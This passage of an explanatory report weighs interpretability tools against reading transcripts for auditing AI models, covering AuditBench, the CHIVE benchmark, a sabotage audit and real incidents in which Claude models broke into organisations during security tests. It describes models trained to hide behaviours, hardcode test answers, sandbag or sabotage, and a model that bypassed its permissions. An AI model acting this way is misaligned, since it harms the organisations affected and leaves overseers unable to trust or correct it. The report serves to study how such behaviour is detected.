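| Example conversations | within 1 point of zero | −3.8 |

The internal tools therefore helped mainly with one of the four kinds of model. The largest gains came from tools that don't use activations. In the best of these, a second language model writes many varied openings, and the subject model continues them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. This raised the success rate to 58 per cent overall. It worked best on the models trained on invented documents, probably because continuing a text is close to what those models were trained to do.

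An internal tool sometimes made a large difference. One model criticised attempts to regulate AI. On the version trained on documents and with the milder training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting alone and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features related to regulation and criticism of government, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with an activation oracle, but in 15 with the text-continuation tool.

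Sheshadri's team had refined the internal tools on some of the models by checking whether the tools' output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. This evidence often didn't help the agent. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A better agent might have used this evidence. The agent, Haiku 4.5, was far from the most capable model available in late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the problem may shrink as agents improve.

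In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model, and reported the results in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and correctly cleared two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time, so this probably wasn't luck. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. They also tested the audit as a whole, so we can't tell from the result how much the internal evidence contributed.

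### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In the 2025 comparison of internal tools mentioned earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how well probes recognise harmful requests. Probes built from sparse autoencoder features generally handled unfamiliar text no better than ordinary probes did.

The ordinary probe has an advantage because it can use anything in the model's activations, while a probe on dictionary features can use only what the dictionary has captured. The ordinary probe also doesn't need a model-written label, which removes one source of error. Someone who knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples of it therefore gains little from a dictionary of features.

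This comparison doesn't show whether either method is better than reading the text. Harmful requests are usually recognisable from their wording, so a language model that reads them may do as well as any probe, though it would use more compute. The comparison also doesn't test the search for concepts that nobody has thought to label. CHIVE also leaves this use of autoencoders largely untested, because every claim already includes the suspected cause.

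### Potts's defence of the field

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts defends the field but concedes much of the case against its usefulness so far. He finds the charge that it isn't making AI safer the hardest to answer. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives to a model. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit or a feature to detect or explain it. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no safety success to cite.

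Potts argues that interpretability research has produced useful results elsewhere and could do so for safety. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for inspecting image networks to design one that set a record on a standard test. The discovery of the attention heads that complete repeated names, described at the start of this report, later helped researchers design better language models of a different type. Potts also rejects the idea that neural networks are too complicated to understand, because people built them and can inspect every part, which biologists cannot do with a cell.

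These examples support the view that studying networks can be useful, but they are weaker evidence for the tools CHIVE tested. Engineers can use a general finding about how networks work in every later design, whereas a safety team investigating one incident needs the right answer about one model and usually has no later chance to check it.

Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging whether a model was safe, he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and models are tested in more adversarial situations. CHIVE's results are consistent with this advice, since they show that reading activations adds little where behavioural tests work well.

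Since he wrote, Anthropic has reported some results that may count as the missing success story, such as steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 and discovering the faulty training data behind the Russian replies.

### Investigating real incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

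Transcripts were therefore enough to find these incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic scanned for further cases and found the same three incidents, a fourth that had since come to light, and nothing else as serious. The known incidents are a small test of the scan, but a method that misses half of all such cases would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

It is harder to establish why the models did it. According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Anthropic said that one model assumed its targets were simulated and believed its actions were harmless. Later in the same run, the model concluded that one target was real and stopped. The transcript shows that it stopped, which is fairly good evidence that it had previously thought the target was simulated. Activations recorded before the attack could add to that evidence, for example if a verbaliser's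 descriptions of them kept referring to a simulation. But there is no ground truth about what the model believed, so nobody could score those descriptions as CHIVE scores its predictions.

A statement about what a model believes also matters mainly because of the prediction it implies. If a model attacked a company because it thought the company was imaginary, we would expect it not to attack a company it knew was real. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about similar statements in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. One system card says that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it not held that view, and CHIVE found that the tools did not help predict such behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing these claims by changing the prompt or the activations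 where possible, and otherwise treating them as suggestive.

They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much the internal evidence added. The comparison would take little extra work: before anyone looks at the activations, a second investigator could read the transcript and write down an explanation and how confident they are in it.

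Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents independently with wide access to transcripts. A second review can expose careless reasoning or a convenient interpretation, but it can't establish what the model believed.

### Whether these tests resemble a model that hides its reasoning

Safety researchers worry most about a model that knows it is doing something wrong and conceals it. Neither the planted behaviours nor CHIVE's everyday surprises are quite like this, and results from the two are probably biased in opposite directions.

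Tests on planted behaviours probably overstate how well internal tools work. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training the model on a narrow subject, which leaves conspicuous traces. For example, when a model has been trained to keep a word secret, an investigator can often find the word by looking for a concept that is active just before the model answers but appears nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is why the same kinds of tool did well in earlier audits and badly in theirs. An ordinary mistake is caused by something in the prompt, so no concept looks out of place.

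For the same reason, CHIVE may make internal tools look too weak. The transcript reader already has the text that causes each behaviour and only has to recognise its importance. Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, wrote in a comment on its forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that he had expected more from the tools where behavioural tests are hard to apply. One of his examples is a model that refrains from harming someone because it has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. Checking this by experiment would require a realistic scenario in which the model could kill somebody, which is very hard to build. His other example is an answer with a flaw that the model has detected but that is too subtle for people to notice.

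Marks still regards CHIVE as a fair test that the tools could have passed. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its written reasoning was that the show had been a big hit. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only four of 30 responses. The reason in the transcript was false, and a tool could have helped by showing that the model's activations emphasised the show's position. Another commenter suggests that some of these behaviours may be little more than habits learned from the training data, which would leave hardly any reasoning for a tool to find.

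The predictors in CHIVE were also much more capable than the models they studied. Opus 4.8 could often identify from the text where Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B had gone wrong. A safety team investigating a new frontier model has no reader more capable than the model itself. If the transcript reader does worse in that situation, internal tools could help more.

The tools may not help even when the transcript leaves them more room to. Karvonen's team repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning written out, then kept only the claims on which the transcript reader was unsure. The reader's score fell from 0.87 to 0.78, and the tools still added nothing. The tools might do better on a model that hides its reasoning, which would make the transcript less informative in a different way, but this result is a reason not to assume so.

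The AuditBench models with the harsher training against confession are a closer match, because they had learned to conceal something. On those that learned their behaviour from example conversations, no tool improved on ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. This is surprising for tools that read activations, since the training penalised what the models said and not what they represented internally. Two of the five internal tools steer the model and then depend on what it says, so the average for all five is a slightly unfair test of reading activations. But the three that read activations directly hardly helped either.

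Behavioural methods have failed on concealment too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 auditing game, in which investigators who could only talk to the models could not identify the ones deliberately underperforming on tests. In such a case it makes sense to try an internal tool, even one with a poor record elsewhere, because there may be no better source of evidence. If the tool's output shows signs of concealment, investigators can look for confirmation in the training data or by steering the model. If it shows none, they have learned very little, because the tools usually missed what was there in the models most like this one.
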